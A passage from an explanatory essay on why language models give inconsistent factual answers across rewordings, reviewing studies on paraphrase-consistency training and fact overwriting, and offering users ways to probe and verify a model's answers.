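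Part of Llama's gain may come from how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which this same Llama model was fully reliable under one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to the model would tend to make it look more consistent on questions picked for its inconsistency. The other two models, which were not used to select the questions, improved much less on general knowledge, by 0.19 and 0.07 points.

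Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the difficult paraphrases their generator had produced. They then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question from SimpleQuestions, the source of the training data, and PopQA, another set of factual questions.

| | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on all wordings | 6.1 → 16.9% | 3.8 → 8.1% |
| Correct on at least one wording | 38.3 → 35.4% | 24.3 → 23.0% |
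| Average accuracy | 21.2 → 26.4% | 14.3 → 17.0% |

Among the SimpleQuestions items that the model answered correctly at least once, the share it answered correctly every time rose from 16 percent before training to 48 percent afterwards. The pattern also held with paraphrases from three other models. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more consistent on facts it could already produce, rather than learning many new ones.

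However, the second row suggests that the training may also have made the model give some wrong answers more consistently. Some questions that got a correct answer under at least one wording before training got none afterwards. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but others may have been real memories that the training suppressed. The study doesn't report how often the model now gives the same *wrong* answer to every wording, such as "Lund" every time for Brandt.

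### Overwriting one of the claims

An engineer who knew that Brandt studied at Uppsala could train the model on the correct answer until it stopped producing "Lund". *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this kind of correction can damage the model's knowledge of unrelated facts.

Researchers taught GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 others. When the second set didn't contradict anything the small GPT-2 model had learned, the model still got about 93 percent of the first 2,000 right, or more than 98 percent if the researchers updated only neurons that earlier training had used little. They then trained the model on 1,000 facts that contradicted the second set. Its accuracy on the first 2,000 facts fell sharply whichever neurons they updated, even though the contradictions were unrelated to those facts. They report that accuracy could drop below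 60 percent after only 10 to 100 contradictory facts.

*Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models (2024)* reports a similar side effect. Inserting a fact that conflicted with a model's knowledge affected what the model made up in response to logically unrelated prompts.

The largest model that Clemente and colleagues tested had 6 billion parameters and is several years old, and they say it is hard to track damage across all the knowledge stored in a much larger model. Their experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining, where conflicting documents are mixed together and nobody is trying to replace one claim with another. Their results give a good reason to check unrelated facts after a correction, but they don't show that correcting one fact about a chemist would ruin a current model.

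They suggest that models should keep conflicting claims along with their context. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet remember both classifications, and when and why the change happened. A training system would first have to detect the conflict. A simple classifier using a pretrained GPT-2 model's internal activity could tell whether a statement was familiar, new or contradictory about 95 percent of the time. That figure may be too high, because the "new" facts were about invented subjects such as Sylvan Myrthil, whose mother tongue was Sylvan, and the classifier may have partly been detecting strange names.

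### Agreement and belief

Suppose one of these repairs works, and the model now answers "Uppsala" to every wording. The consistent answer could be a belief, but the training only rewarded matching answers. The model might still accept "Lund" when a user suggests it, just as Davidson and colleagues' retrained models accepted both old and new answers. It might also name the supervisor from the Lund documents. It would be reasonable to call the new answer a belief if the change spread to related questions, to advice about which archive to visit and to the model's internal marker of truth. Training on neighbouring facts or on the model's own inferences seems more likely to achieve this than training on paraphrases alone.

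The repaired model would also pass the safety test as stated, because no ordinary rewording now produces "Lund". But it may still be right by luck, this time in how it was trained. If a slightly different set of paraphrases would have settled the model on "Lund", the same method could easily have made it consistently wrong. The café clock is consistent too, since it always shows 4.35. Picking the model's most common answer doesn't help much with accuracy either, since a majority vote across wordings barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA.

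The answer "Most accounts give Uppsala, but some give Lund" would often serve the user better. It is true wherever Brandt studied, and the user learns from it what to check. A model that suspends judgment about her university could assert it without breaking any of the norms, as long as it knows that the accounts differ.

Reporting every conflict would be a mistake, though. OLMo's training text has documents on both sides of whether vaccines cause autism, so "Sources disagree" would be badly misleading about vaccines even though it accurately describes the documents. A useful report has to weigh the sources as well as count them, and leave out disagreements that better evidence has settled. For Brandt, if all forty Lund documents copy the same biography, the report should include that too.

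### What a careful listener can do

A user can find many of these conflicts without access to the model's parameters by asking the same question in several wordings. Suppose a model answers "Uppsala" to seven of ten wordings and "Lund" to the other three. A user who tries two of those wordings at random will see both answers 47 percent of the time. With three wordings the figure is 70 percent, and with five it is 92 percent. Each wording should go into a new conversation. It helps to change the vocabulary as well as the word order, for example by asking about a "PhD" instead of a "doctorate".

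Disagreement among a model's answers to paraphrases of a question is a good reason to stop relying on them, but agreement is a much weaker reason to trust them. If five independent witnesses were each right 70 percent of the time, and Uppsala and Lund were the only possible answers, five votes for Uppsala would favour it by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Five answers from one model aren't independent, because they all come from the same parameters and training text. A second chatbot adds less evidence than it seems to, since it has probably learned from many of the same web pages.

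The user should therefore ask for sources, find them, and check that they support the claim, because models can invent references. Several web pages with the same phrasing may be copies of one biography. The best place to check where Brandt earned her doctorate is the title page of her thesis, which the library of one of the two universities should have.
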